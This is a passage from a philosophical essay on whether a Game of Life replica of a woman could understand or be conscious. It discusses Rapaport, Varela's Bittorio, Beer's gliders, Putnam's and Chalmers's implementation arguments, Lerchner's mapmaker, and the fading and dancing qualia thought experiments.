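- from F₂(A, B), one may write A;
- from F₂(A, B), one may write B;
- from A together with B, one may write F₂(A, B).

Anyone who uses these for a while may notice that F₂ behaves exactly like "and". Rapaport thinks a person could come to understand the whole system just by getting used to it. We usually explain one set of marks using another that we already understand, but the explanations have to stop somewhere, and he thinks they stop with a system we have simply got used to.

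This is convincing for "and", whose meaning is little more than such rules. "Apple" is harder, because it is supposed to refer to something that isn't a word. Rapaport answers by combining the set of words, S, and the set of things they stand for, T, into one larger set, U = S ∪ T. The connection between "apple" and an apple links a member of S to a member of T, so it is a relation among the members of U. He defines syntax as the properties and relations of the members of any set, which makes the connection part of U's syntax. In a person, he says, T consists of perceptions of apples, so both S and T are neurons firing in one head.

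This account fits the grid better than it fits a head, because in the grid the word, the perception and the apple itself are all patterns of cells that follow one rule. Searle objects that the perceptions are just more symbols. Rapaport agrees, but says that this is how semantics works.

His definition of syntax is so broad that it makes the argument too easy. It counts even the distance between the cup and the chair as part of the room's syntax. If everything is syntactic, meaning is too. Searle's premise was about rules that respond only to the shapes of symbols, and using the word "syntax" more broadly doesn't show that following those rules produces understanding. The real disagreement is about whether a perception in the head, properly connected with the word, is enough for understanding.

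A word's role also doesn't settle what the word refers to. Rapaport points out that one set of marks can fit different things. The rules of group theory, for instance, are true of whole numbers under addition and also of pairs of whole numbers. The woman's word and the replica's have matching roles, but the woman deals with fruit and the replica with patterns. Putnam had made a similar point with Twin Earth, a planet where people use the word "water" just as we do, but for a liquid that isn't H₂O. Rapaport replies that a word has no single meaning. Its relation to a concept is one kind of meaning, and its relation to things in the world is another. On this view, the replica shares the first kind with the woman but perhaps not the second. Saying "I know what I mean" doesn't show whether they share the second, since both of them would say it.

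### Meaning that depends on experience

While many philosophers looked for meaning in a speaker's connections with the world, Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, continued to treat it as subjective and tied to consciousness. Harnad has also come to think that grounding symbols in the world isn't enough. In 2012 he argued that even a robot whose symbols had the right connections with the world would lack something, such as the feeling of understanding.

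Searle argued that we always think of a thing in some particular way. The woman might think of the apple as a snack, or as the thing to the left of her cup. He held that facts about causes and behaviour, which anyone can observe from outside, can't settle which of these she has in mind. There is a fact about it only because the apple seems a certain way to her. On this theory, the replica's word means something only if the replica is conscious, so we can't use the earlier points about patterns and real apples to decide what the word means until we know whether she is.

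One objection to basing meaning on experience is that the woman knows apples grow on trees even when she is asleep. Searle replied that such a state counts as mental because it could become conscious. Experience also seems unable to determine what she refers to, since seeing a real apple, a good wax one and (if the replica is conscious) an encoded one might all feel exactly the same. Experience may be necessary for meaning, but something else has to determine which apples the word "apple" is about.

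Nunes and Antunes also say that symbols need grounding in experience, but they mean something less demanding. They define grounding a symbol as updating one's model of the world in situations where the symbol matters to one's goals. The replica does this whenever she learns that a certain apple is too sour for a pie, whether or not she tastes it.

### Bittorio

The biologist Francisco Varela wanted to find the simplest possible system for which some things in its surroundings would matter and others wouldn't. He held that what is relevant to a system depends on how it is organised and on its history of interaction with its environment, which he called *structural coupling*. In *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, Varela (1988) complained that people still found this idea mysterious because they lacked examples, and he offered one that he thought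 completely transparent.

*The Embodied Mind* (Varela, Thompson and Rosch, 1991) made the example well known under the name Bittorio. Bittorio is a ring of cells, each 0 or 1, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The ring is surrounded by random 0s and 1s. When a cell touches one of these, it takes that value, and the rule continues from the ring's new state.

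Under some rules these collisions leave no visible trace, because the ring soon returns to uniformity or was too irregular to begin with. Under others, a collision can move the ring from one lasting pattern to another. With one such rule, a second collision at the same place undoes the first, so only an odd number of collisions makes a lasting difference. The book describes this ring as recognising odd sequences. The soup contains every sort of sequence, and nobody designed the ring to pick out odd ones. Varela and his colleagues see a minimal kind of significance in the fact that only those have a lasting effect on it.

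A lamp with a pull cord does the same thing. An odd number of pulls changes whether it is on and an even number doesn't, but few people would say that odd numbers have significance for the lamp. "Recognising" is a description we add. Bittorio also has nothing at stake, since the ring goes on existing whatever the soup does.

Varela (1997) himself didn't think a simulation could have everything an organism has. He argues that an organism's history of coupling is inseparable from its existence, and that simulations "can only be a help, not a reconstitution". By that standard, the replica would help us understand the woman but wouldn't be another living thing. Varela also predicts that all functionalist approaches to life will fail. He says evidence could refute this prediction, but a perfect replica wouldn't, because he and the functionalists would disagree about whether the replica was alive.

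### What a glider can distinguish

A glider, unlike Bittorio, can be destroyed. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, began to study gliders as models of living things in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). *Autopoiesis*, or self-production, is a term from Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the parts that keep it going, as a living cell does. In a glider, the grid cells that are on at one step produce the arrangement that keeps the glider going at the next. Beer also counts the off cells around them as part of the glider, because turning on the wrong ones destroys it.

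Twenty-four cells surround a glider in this wider sense, so its immediate surroundings can take 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 forms. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, tried every form on the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket. All but 93,788 destroy both shapes. The wedge survives 72,440 forms and the rocket 22,496, including 1,148 that both survive.

The survivable surroundings fall into six classes, according to the glider's shape and how it changes. Surroundings in the same class have the same effect on the glider, so which of them it met makes no difference to how it responds later. Beer works out why each class has the members it does. For example, in one kind of change, an off cell in the wedge has to stay off even though three of its neighbours within the glider are on. Conway's rule turns an off cell on if exactly three of its neighbours are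 on, so a particular outside cell must also be on, to make four. This and similar constraints fix seven of the 24 outside cells and allow six others only four patterns between them. The remaining eleven can be on or off, which gives 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 surroundings in the class.

These classes make sense only in relation to what a glider needs to continue. They don't correspond to anything like "food" or "predator", and an observer who looked only at the surroundings would have no reason to group those surroundings as Beer does. Maturana and Varela call the set of interactions that a system can survive its *cognitive domain*, and say that the system "knows" the surroundings involved. Beer admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

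When Beer left the grid to run by itself, only 4,458 of the 72,440 surroundings that the wedge can survive for one step still had a glider after two steps, and 2,241 had one after more than ten. The rest of the grid was empty in these tests, because larger surroundings have too many possible forms to check. But for small enough grids, *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) derives every life a glider could have. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) use the glider's own organisation to derive the limits of what it can survive, and Gaul (2025) extends the approach to a broader family of cellular automata, so it doesn't depend on Conway's rule.

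Ezequiel Di Paolo has questioned whether self-production is enough to give anything significance. He argues that self-production gives only two values, survival and disintegration, whereas things can go better or worse for a real organism, which also regulates itself when it gets close to its limits. Beer replies that a glider does more than survive or fall apart. Different surroundings leave it in different states, which affect what it can survive next, and he thinks these states amount to implicit valuations of its situation. But Di Paolo was asking for a system that does something about its own danger, and a glider's state can make its next encounter more or less dangerous without the glider adjusting anything in response.

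A glider also can't misrepresent its surroundings, though it is sensitive to them. Beer defines the classes of surroundings by what the glider does, so it could never respond to one as though it belonged to a different class. When the woman bites into a wax apple, she has mistaken it for a real one, and a theory of meaning should explain why that is a mistake. Dretske's explanation relied on teaching, Millikan's on natural selection and Fodor's on one-way dependence, and the replica could satisfy at least Fodor's. Beer's analysis has no comparable explanation of how a glider could be wrong.

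## When a physical system counts as running a cellular automaton

We have assumed so far that some host really runs the grid. *Implementation* is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. Searle came to think that this relation exists only relative to an observer, and he argued for this in the 1990 lecture where he compared the brain to a nail. If he is right, whether the stones in the desert encode a woman depends on how somebody chooses to interpret them.

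### The wall and the word processor

Searle argues that computers are defined in terms of 0s and 1s, not physical effects. A carburettor is defined by its physical effects, so it can be made of brass or steel, but nobody says it could be made of pigeons. Cognitive scientists do say such things about computers, and Searle thinks only the definition lets them. Zenon Pylyshyn mentioned pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine, and Ned Block described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Searle objects that anyone can label anything with 0s and 1s. He says some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, and that a big enough wall would run every program, including any program that runs in a brain.

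Searle's wall argument is different from his Chinese room argument, and he says he should have seen it ten years earlier. It is supposed to show that physical properties alone don't make anything a symbol, which goes further than the Chinese room's intended conclusion that symbols alone don't have meaning.

John Searle makes a bold claim, that any large object runs any program, and a more cautious one, that even a laptop computes only relative to an observer. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out a wall running the word processor WordStar, but that this wouldn't help, because the laptop's computation would still depend on an observer. A rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one, and in his view a laptop's voltages are 0s and 1s only in that way.

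### Putnam's proof

Hilary Putnam, once a leading defender of computational functionalism, gave a detailed proof of something close to the bold claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). The proof concerns *finite-state automata*, which have a finite list of states and a table of which state follows which. A blinker, taken as a whole, is a very simple one that alternates between a horizontal state and a vertical state. Putnam's example also alternates between two states, so his proof applies to the blinker once the states are renamed.

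1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks outside it keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the next, and so on up to s₇. Since no total state comes back, these sets don't overlap.
3. Say that the rock is in state h whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state v whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
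4. The rock then goes through h, v, h, v, h, v, h. If h stands for "horizontal" and v for "vertical", it has followed the blinker's table for seven minutes.
5. Each state also causes the next. Someone who knew the rock's state, the laws of nature and everything that reached the rock from outside could work out how it would change.

The same method works for any other automaton if we write down the sequence of states it would go through and group the minutes to match. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, every rock would have one. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind.

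Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, attacks Putnam's claim about causes. To predict the rock's next minute, Putnam's all-knowing observer has to know what will reach the rock *during* that minute, which comes close to being told the answer. A slightly warmer breeze at 12:03 could have put the rock into a state outside all seven sets. Chalmers doesn't object to grouping unrelated states of the rock together, though many readers feel that the trick lies there, because he knows of no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out.

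### A clock that blinks

A good clock doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps ticking in any breeze. Suppose a clock ticks once a second, and a 5-by-5 Life grid with its opposite edges joined contains only one blinker. We can match the two by having odd ticks stand for the horizontal blinker and even ticks for the vertical one. The match is perfect and will last as long as the clock does.

Now ask what would happen if somebody flipped a cell. If the right-hand cell of the horizontal blinker went off, the two cells left would each have only one neighbour on, and no off cell would touch more than two. The whole grid would be empty at the next step. If instead the cell above the middle came on, the next step would have seven cells on:

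```
blinker      one cell added      next step
. . .        . O .               O O O
O O O        O O O               O O O
. . .        . . .               . O .
```

The clock has nothing that corresponds to either change. It has no right-hand cell to turn off, and it would keep alternating between "horizontal" and "vertical" whatever anyone did to the blinker.

The clock copies what Chalmers calls a *trace*, the states that an automaton goes through on one run. He requires a physical system to have the whole table, including the transitions that never come up. If the system *were* in a state that stands for P, however it got there, it would have to go into one that stands for P's successor. He compares this to a law of nature. If bodies attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, there would be no law of gravity. Philosophers call a system's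 ability to respond correctly to states that don't occur *counterfactual sensitivity*. Tim Maudlin and Mark Bishop have doubted that unused possibilities can matter to experience, but one can require them for running a program without deciding whether they matter to experience.

For a Life cell, the whole table covers the 512 possible arrangements of the cell and its eight neighbours. The blinker uses only 27 of these across all 25 cells, and its middle cell alternates between two, a row of three and a column of three. A physical system that runs Life must also be set up to produce the correct next state for the other 485.

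Chalmers repairs Putnam's proof to show that even this isn't strict enough. He adds a dial to the clock. The dial can be anything that stays at the setting it is given, such as marks on a rock. Setting 1 stands for the undamaged blinker. Setting 2 stands for the blinker without its right-hand cell at the first tick, and for the empty grid at every later tick. Further settings cover the rest of the grid's 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 configurations. If the clock and dial were in any of these states, they would go on to the right next state. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial runs every finite-state automaton that takes no input, provided the clock never runs out of new states.

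Considering only automata that take input wouldn't avoid this problem for the replica, because its whole world is inside the grid. Such automata have to react differently to different inputs, but Chalmers finds that this requirement doesn't help much in other cases either. For example, one device might answer 0 to everything, while another checks whether each number it receives is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as running the prime-checking automaton.

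### One part for each cell

The dial trick works because it treats the entire grid as one undivided state. Chalmers therefore turns to what he calls *combinatorial-state automata*. The state of such an automaton is a list of parts,

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ],

and for each part there is a function that gives its next value from the old list. A cellular automaton fits this format naturally, with one entry per cell. To run it, a physical system must have a distinct physical region for each entry, and the regions must cause one another to change as the functions require. Where a part depends only on its neighbours, as in Life, the conditions can be local too. For the 5-by-5 grid there are 25 × 512 = 12,800 of them.

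The clock and dial now fail, because no region of the dial belongs to the right-hand cell. If each cell had its own clock and a timetable for switching on and off, the twenty-five clocks, each in its own place, would display a blinker correctly. But if someone changed one clock, its neighbours would still follow their timetables, so this system fails too. An array of real cells that switch in response to the cells next to them passes.

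In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) estimates how likely a physical system is to run an automaton by accident. An automaton with 1,000 parts that each have ten possible values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states. Each state sets a condition that only one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results satisfies, so the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets every condition is below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). This estimate treats the wall's behaviour as random, which it isn't, but nobody has given a reason to think that molecules in plaster would respond to a changed molecule as WordStar responds to a changed letter. Chalmers grants that he can't prove the wall isn't running WordStar, since for all anyone knows every proton has an infinitely rich inner structure.

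This refutes Searle's bold claim about as well as anything could, but not the cautious one. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defends the cautious claim with a single logic gate, an example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". The paper concludes that what a device computes always depends on an observer's choice.

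Life has the same ambiguity. If we swap the labels "on" and "off" in an array of real cells that follows Conway's rule, the array follows a different rule, under which an off cell comes on unless exactly five or six of its neighbours are on, and an on cell goes off only if exactly five are. The original and swapped descriptions both pass all 12,800 tests.

Chalmers accepts that one system can run many computations, but he denies that this makes any of them unreal. The array objectively runs both Life and the swapped rule. Swapping the labels also doesn't change the array's *causal organisation*, meaning the pattern of which parts affect which others and how. A functionalist who ties the mind to that pattern, and not to the names of the states, has no reason to worry about the gate. Searle could still say that calling the pattern a computation adds something only an observer can supply, but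 that point is about the word "computation", which the replica's defenders don't need.

### Objections to the definition

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, finds the combinatorial-state automaton format unclear, because it doesn't plainly show which algorithm a system follows, and too powerful. Such an automaton can do any computation in a single step, and without added restrictions it can "compute" uncomputable functions. Chalmers had acknowledged that automata with infinitely many parts need restrictions to prevent their rules from containing an infinite amount of information, but he didn't specify them.

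These complaints matter less here than they do for a general model of computation, because Life has its own restrictions. Each cell's next state depends on nine cells and is set by a table of 512 lines, and translating this into Chalmers's format doesn't let the grid do anything faster.

Brown's other objection applies directly to a replica on a finite grid, which is a finite combinatorial-state automaton that takes no input. He argues that such automata have trivial implementations, very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced combinatorial-state automata to avoid.

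Chalmers himself had found one kind of false implementation. In his example, three parts of a system contain the strings a, b and c. At the next step each part contains the whole string abc, and at the step after that each contains three copies of abc in a row. Every part now carries a complete record of what all the parts were before. An interpreter can therefore use any record to work out what the corresponding cell should be doing, and label the record "on" or "off" accordingly. Changing one part would change all the later records and the interpreter's labels, so the system meets every condition. But the parts only copy strings, and only the interpreter applies Conway's rule, when choosing the labels.

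This method makes the strings grow exponentially. With three parts, they become about 5×10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps. With the 25 cells of the small grid, they grow 25-fold at each step, so after 60 steps a record that began as one symbol would contain more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system, and probably no physically possible one, could run a complex automaton this way.

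He still wants to exclude such cases, because a definition shouldn't depend on the size of the universe. He suggests requiring either a uniform mechanism behind each transition or states that are causally relevant to what the system does, and leaves the details to others. The first requirement seems right for Life, where one kind of switch can turn a cell on for every arrangement with three neighbours on. Until somebody works out the details, the definition is incomplete. It still counts copying machines larger than the universe, but it doesn't count walls.

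### When one computation runs inside another

The demand for a separate region creates the opposite problem when the grid contains a computer that runs a model of the woman's brain. The program stores each neuron as a number, and it may move that number around. Ordinary computers with virtual memory also put an item wherever there is free space and keep a pointer to its address, so the item has no region of its own. On a strict reading of the demand, these computers wouldn't count as running their own software.

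Chalmers offers two solutions. The first is to relax the condition that the parts be separate, although nobody has said how far it can be relaxed before walls pass the test again. The second is to split the question into two steps. The physical cells run Life by the strict test, and the step from Life to the brain model is then pure mathematics, involving pointers and codes but no further physical facts.

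The flip test still works reasonably well with this layering. If someone alters the gliders that store one neuron's voltage so that they encode a higher voltage, the machine will read the new number and calculate what the other neurons would do. But the altered gliders must still encode a valid number. A single stray cell in a glider loop may wreck the whole machine, leaving nothing in the grid that corresponds to a neuron. A bullet can do similar damage to a brain, and Chalmers leaves room for a clause that excludes extraordinary circumstances.

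The code must also specify in advance when to read the grid, for example each time the program completes a pass. One step of the brain model takes a vast number of Life steps, and partway through it some neurons have their new values while others still have the old ones.

The same problem comes up when one processor updates the cells of a grid in turn. Suppose it works from left to right along each row, starting at the top, and overwrites cells as it goes. With a horizontal blinker, the cell above the middle correctly comes on. The next cell to the right should stay off, since only two of its neighbours were on, but the new cell makes three, so it comes on. Like Gardner's players, the processor has to keep the old generation until it has worked out the new one. If it then copies the results back to fixed addresses, each cell has its own region, and all 512 conditions hold for each cell at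 the end of every pass. An ordinary computer can therefore pass Chalmers's test for running Life.

A person with pencil and paper can also run Life, as long as they follow the rule. Two clerks could fill identical notebooks with blinkers, one by counting neighbours and the other by noticing that the pictures alternate and copying the pattern. If someone rubbed out a cell overnight, the first clerk would draw an empty grid in the morning, while the second would draw another blinker. Only the first clerk is running Life, even though the notebooks are identical.

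Every influence between cells on the page passes through the clerk, but Chalmers doesn't think this disqualifies the page. He says that the man in the Chinese room merely facilitates the causal relations among the marks on paper, and that different marks would still have led to different later marks. The marks have a different causal organisation from the man's brain, so Chalmers expects two minds. He proposes to ascribe a mind to a pair consisting of a physical system and one of the automata it runs. For the replica, the relevant automaton is the one that models the woman, not Life itself, since a grid with only a blinker in it also runs Life. Anyone who thinks, as Fodor did, that the route of an influence matters will want further conditions, because these specify only which changes lead to which.

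Searle thinks that describing a computer in layers only makes the observer's contribution more obvious. A computer multiplies six by eight by adding, adds by manipulating binary digits, and so on down to single 0s and 1s. He says defenders of computational theories of the mind readily admit that the multiplication depends on the observer but insist that the 0s and 1s are really there. He sees no reason to treat the 0s and 1s differently. One can reply that the defenders shouldn't have made that admission about the multiplication. If the eight had been a nine, the machine would have produced 54, and that is a fact about the machine at the level of multiplication.

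### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind uses the observer to argue that computation could never produce experience. He starts from the same idea of a mapping as Chalmers and argues roughly as follows.

1. A physical system runs a computation when a mapping f links its states to abstract ones. If the physical state p leads to p′, and f(p) = A, then f(p′) must be the state A′ that the algorithm puts after A.
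2. The abstract states are concepts, and only a creature with experiences has those. Someone forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and keeping what they have in common. A program that sorts data into clusters finds a statistical centre, but no experience makes that centre a concept of anything.
3. Physics supplies stable states but no symbols. A transistor may settle near 5 volts by itself. Treating a whole range of voltages as the one symbol "1" is something else, which Lerchner calls *alphabetization*. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit and no event at all in the computation.
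4. The mapping f therefore exists only for an experiencing agent who has the concepts and assigns symbols to them. Lerchner calls this agent the *mapmaker*.
5. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. The real order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation. Computation can't produce something that has to exist before there is any computation.

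He supports the claim about symbols with the *melody paradox*. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages, which can be read as a tune, the same tune backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. He adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and that it would do the same if the symbol meant nothing.

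The melody paradox is weaker than it looks because, like Putnam's rock example, it concerns only a single series of states. Far fewer readings fit if the system must also be one that would have responded correctly to states it never entered. Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Lerchner, acknowledge that fewer readings remain as a logical system gets more complex, but add that its function always depends on which voltage we count as "true". The remark about pain applies equally to neurons, which fire when a membrane reaches a threshold. Lerchner would answer that in a brain the experience is part of the physics. That may be true, but the gate example doesn't show that experience isn't also part of the physics in an array of cells.

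The argument depends mostly on the claim that concepts require experience, which functionalists reject. They can also grant that without minds nobody would *call* anything a computation, just as nobody would call anything a mountain. But even then, each cell in an array of real cells would still respond to its neighbours.

Kanai makes this reply in a slogan that Bishop and Nasuto quote: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." On his view, which he calls intrinsic computational functionalism, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system actually affect one another, not on how they are labelled. Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is still a type, which many different systems could share. They say that types are abstract, so somebody has to decide which systems belong to this one. But their own candidate for the basis of consciousness, self-maintaining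 metabolism, is also a type, since many different organisms share it. Things can also belong to a type without anyone deciding that they do. Storms, for example, produced rain before anyone classified them as storms.

Their other, more substantial answer to Kanai is that two systems could have the same causal organisation although only one is alive, and only the living one has anything at stake in what happens to it. This is a real disagreement about what consciousness needs, but it no longer depends on a mapmaker.

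The philosopher Ron Chrisley argues that even if computation isn't enough for consciousness, it doesn't follow that a computer can't be conscious. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, which also takes a good driver and a competent pit crew, but a McLaren can still win, and the car contributes to the win. Computation might likewise be one necessary part of what produces consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto accept this logic but reply that the physical processes involved would produce consciousness on their own, and that "computation" would only be a description of some of them.

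Lerchner thinks an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, whatever program it ran. The LessWrong post *Computation Enables Action* calls it absurd to say that an artificial system couldn't be conscious, since there is nothing magical about biological brains, and Lerchner doesn't claim otherwise. By his standard, an array of real cells might have experiences because of its material or its dynamics, but not because it runs Life.

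*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's whole argument and adds three conditions that a mapmaker must meet. Bishop and Nasuto report that a critic named Seraphina accuses Lerchner of circular reasoning, and they use Ganesh's work to make the same charge against his opponents. Ganesh says that people who cite conscious machines as support for functionalism have never observed that any machine is conscious, but infer it from functionalism. That is a fair complaint about such evidence, but Lerchner's step about concepts still begs the question, even if his opponents do too.

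Bishop and Nasuto also point out that Lerchner's case is less new than it appears. In 1980, Searle had already distinguished simulating a thing from producing it. Lerchner also follows Searle in arguing that a robot's sensors only give its program more symbols to handle.

Bishop and Nasuto then propose a test that is supposed to work without anyone mapping physical states onto computational ones. A system is conscious only if it *is* the relevant physical process, and simulating that process isn't enough. The array of cells is clearly not the woman's brain, but we can't apply the test to the replica until someone specifies the relevant process. They say it is the self-production, or autopoiesis, of living organisms, and cite mathematical results by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie which, they say, prove that gradually adding parts to a mechanism could never achieve this. Even if those results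 are sound, they concern which systems maintain themselves, not whether only such systems have experiences.

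## Whether the same causal organisation brings the same experience

If a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a critic may say, then a grid that simulates a woman tasting coffee contains no taste.

### Storms, sums and chess games

Simulations share some properties with the things they simulate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the example of software that copies the logic gates of a desktop calculator. When someone types 2 + 2 and it shows 4, it has really added the numbers. Digital money is also real money, and two simulated people who play chess are playing a real game, which checkmate ends as it would on a wooden board. Other properties are not shared, so a digital tikka masala cannot feed anyone.

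Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves a system's causal organisation. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Flying isn't an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same organisation as one in the air. Digestion isn't one either, because metal parts that affected one another in the same pattern as a stomach's parts would break down no food. Being a tube of toothpaste isn't one, because peanut butter could replace the toothpaste without changing the organisation, and wetness and mass aren't invariants either. Addition and chess are organisational invariants, since a king, for example, can be a carved piece, a magnetic disc or a pattern of gliders.

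Chalmers accepts that copying a system's causal organisation doesn't preserve most of its properties. The objection that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is therefore right about most properties, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether experience is like wetness, which a simulation lacks, or like addition, which a simulation can carry out.

In a 1981 dialogue about the Turing test, Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a simulated storm is wet to simulated people. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make a similar point without mentioning people. Simulated water can make a simulated body float and can dissolve simulated salt, so something in the simulation may play the role of water even though the computer stays dry.

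Hofstadter's reply works well for water but helps less with experience. Being wet is a relation between water and the thing it touches, so the storm can be wet to some things and not to others. But if the woman in the grid burns her tongue, either someone is in pain or nobody is, and Hofstadter assumes that there is someone there to feel it.

### What the principle says

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance, under which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. The grain must be fine enough to fix everything the system would do, which in a brain probably means the level of neurons. This organisation can be specified as a combinatorial-state automaton, whatever the parts are made of. The two systems must also be in matching states,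 because otherwise a sleeping person would have to share the experiences of a functionally identical twin who was awake.

The principle is a proposed law of nature, so it allows for unconscious copies of people in a world with different laws. It also leaves open which materials can have the right organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if only systems with neurons are conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent anything else from being organised in the right way. The replica thought experiment assumes that a grid can have that organisation.

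Intuitions about crowds and water pipes can't settle whether the principle is true, since it seems just as absurd that neurons could feel anything. Chalmers therefore offers two arguments about replacing a brain bit by bit. Both concern *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the bitterness of coffee.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers replaces neurons with silicon chips. With small arrays of real cells in place of the chips, the argument goes as follows.

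1. Suppose that a brain made entirely of cells would feel nothing, even if it had the same organisation as the woman's brain and controlled the same body.
2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a small array. The array works out when the neuron would have fired. Tiny converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into cell states, and turn the result back into signals, so the neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received anyway.
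3. The surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron in the same way. The two arrays can now exchange signals directly, without converters between them.
4. They continue until a single large grid controls her body. She sips her coffee and says that it is bitter, just as she would have done without the surgery.
5. By step 1, she now feels nothing. Her experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
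6. If it vanished at once, the surgeons could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron. No known fundamental law has a jump like this, and it would be arbitrary for the jump to come at one neuron and not another.
7. If it faded, then halfway through she gets only a faint taste from the coffee and hears the traffic as a distant rumble. But she still says that the coffee is very bitter and complains about the noise. She is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything she is experiencing.
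8. Both outcomes are very implausible, so we should reject step 1.

The arrays have to keep up with the neurons around them. A neuron takes a millisecond to fire, so if an array needed a million steps to compute its response, its cells would have to update a billion times a second.

Chalmers allows that consciousness might come in degrees, but he objects to what the intermediate cases would be like. His argument therefore differs from the familiar trick of removing grains of sand one at a time to "prove" that a single grain is a heap. When someone falls asleep, her abilities fade along with her experience, but in the replacement case her abilities stay the same.

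In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle had imagined a patient like this who isn't mistaken about his experience. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could make up the panic, because the remaining neurons do what they would have done anyway and the replacements do what the missing neurons would have done. If the patient has new beliefs, they have no effect on any process in his head.

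Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that such people have impaired reasoning, while the woman reasons as well as ever.

But all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences correctly comes from people with ordinary brains. Even if experience depended on what neurons are made of, these people could still be reliable, because changes in their experience would normally come with changes in how their neurons behave. The surgery is designed to change the material without changing the behaviour. Anyone who thinks the material matters should therefore expect her judgements to go wrong in this case, and must accept that she could become nearly numb without being able to tell. This counts against their view, but it isn't a contradiction, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it is.

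### Dancing qualia

Even if this argument works, it shows only that the grid brain would have some experience. It might see blue where the woman saw red, and the half-replaced brains along the way might see purples as vivid as her red, so nobody would be wrong about how intense or varied their experience was. Chalmers has a second argument to rule out such differences in experience.

1. Suppose that the woman's coffee cup is red, and that a brain made of cells would see it as blue.
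2. Compare her brain at the start, after 10% of it has been replaced, after 20%, and so on to the end. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So there are two neighbouring stages, only a tenth of a brain apart, whose experiences are noticeably different.
3. Take the woman at the earlier stage. Install the arrays that the next stage would add, but leave the corresponding neurons in place. Fit a switch that determines whether the neurons or the arrays affect the rest of her brain.
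4. Flip the switch. She now has the brain of the next stage, apart from some idle neurons. The cup should therefore change colour before her eyes.
5. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. She doesn't pause or say that anything odd has happened. The surgeons can flip the switch back and forth, so that the colours "dance" while she stares at the cup and notices nothing.
6. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, so he rejects step 1.

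The same method applies if the grid brain has no experience at all. The taste of the coffee would switch between strong and weak without the woman noticing. Chalmers limits each replacement to a small part of the brain because swapping half of it at once might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. This limit leaves open the possibility of very small differences in experience, such as seeing a slightly darker red.

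He also warns that if qualia could change like this, ours might be changing now. The molecules in our neurons change all the time, and he sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should matter if those changes don't. A biologist could suggest that it matters because it replaces a living cell with a chip that isn't alive, whereas ordinary molecular changes leave the cell living.

Performing the experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because the woman would report that the cup had stayed red throughout, as both sides expect.

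### From a wired-in grid to a desert

The woman in these arguments keeps her own body, drinks from a real cup and lives at normal speed, whereas the replica is a pattern in a self-contained grid whose host may run extremely slowly. Extending the arguments from her to the replica takes three more steps, each of which needs its own support.

The first step replaces her surroundings. Surgeons could disconnect the grid brain from her eyes and mouth and connect it to a second grid that encodes a body, a room and a cup. If the signals matched, the grid brain would go on as before, and she wouldn't notice the change. This supports the case for the replica's consciousness only if experience depends solely on what happens in the brain, and some philosophers think that it also depends on contact with the outside world.

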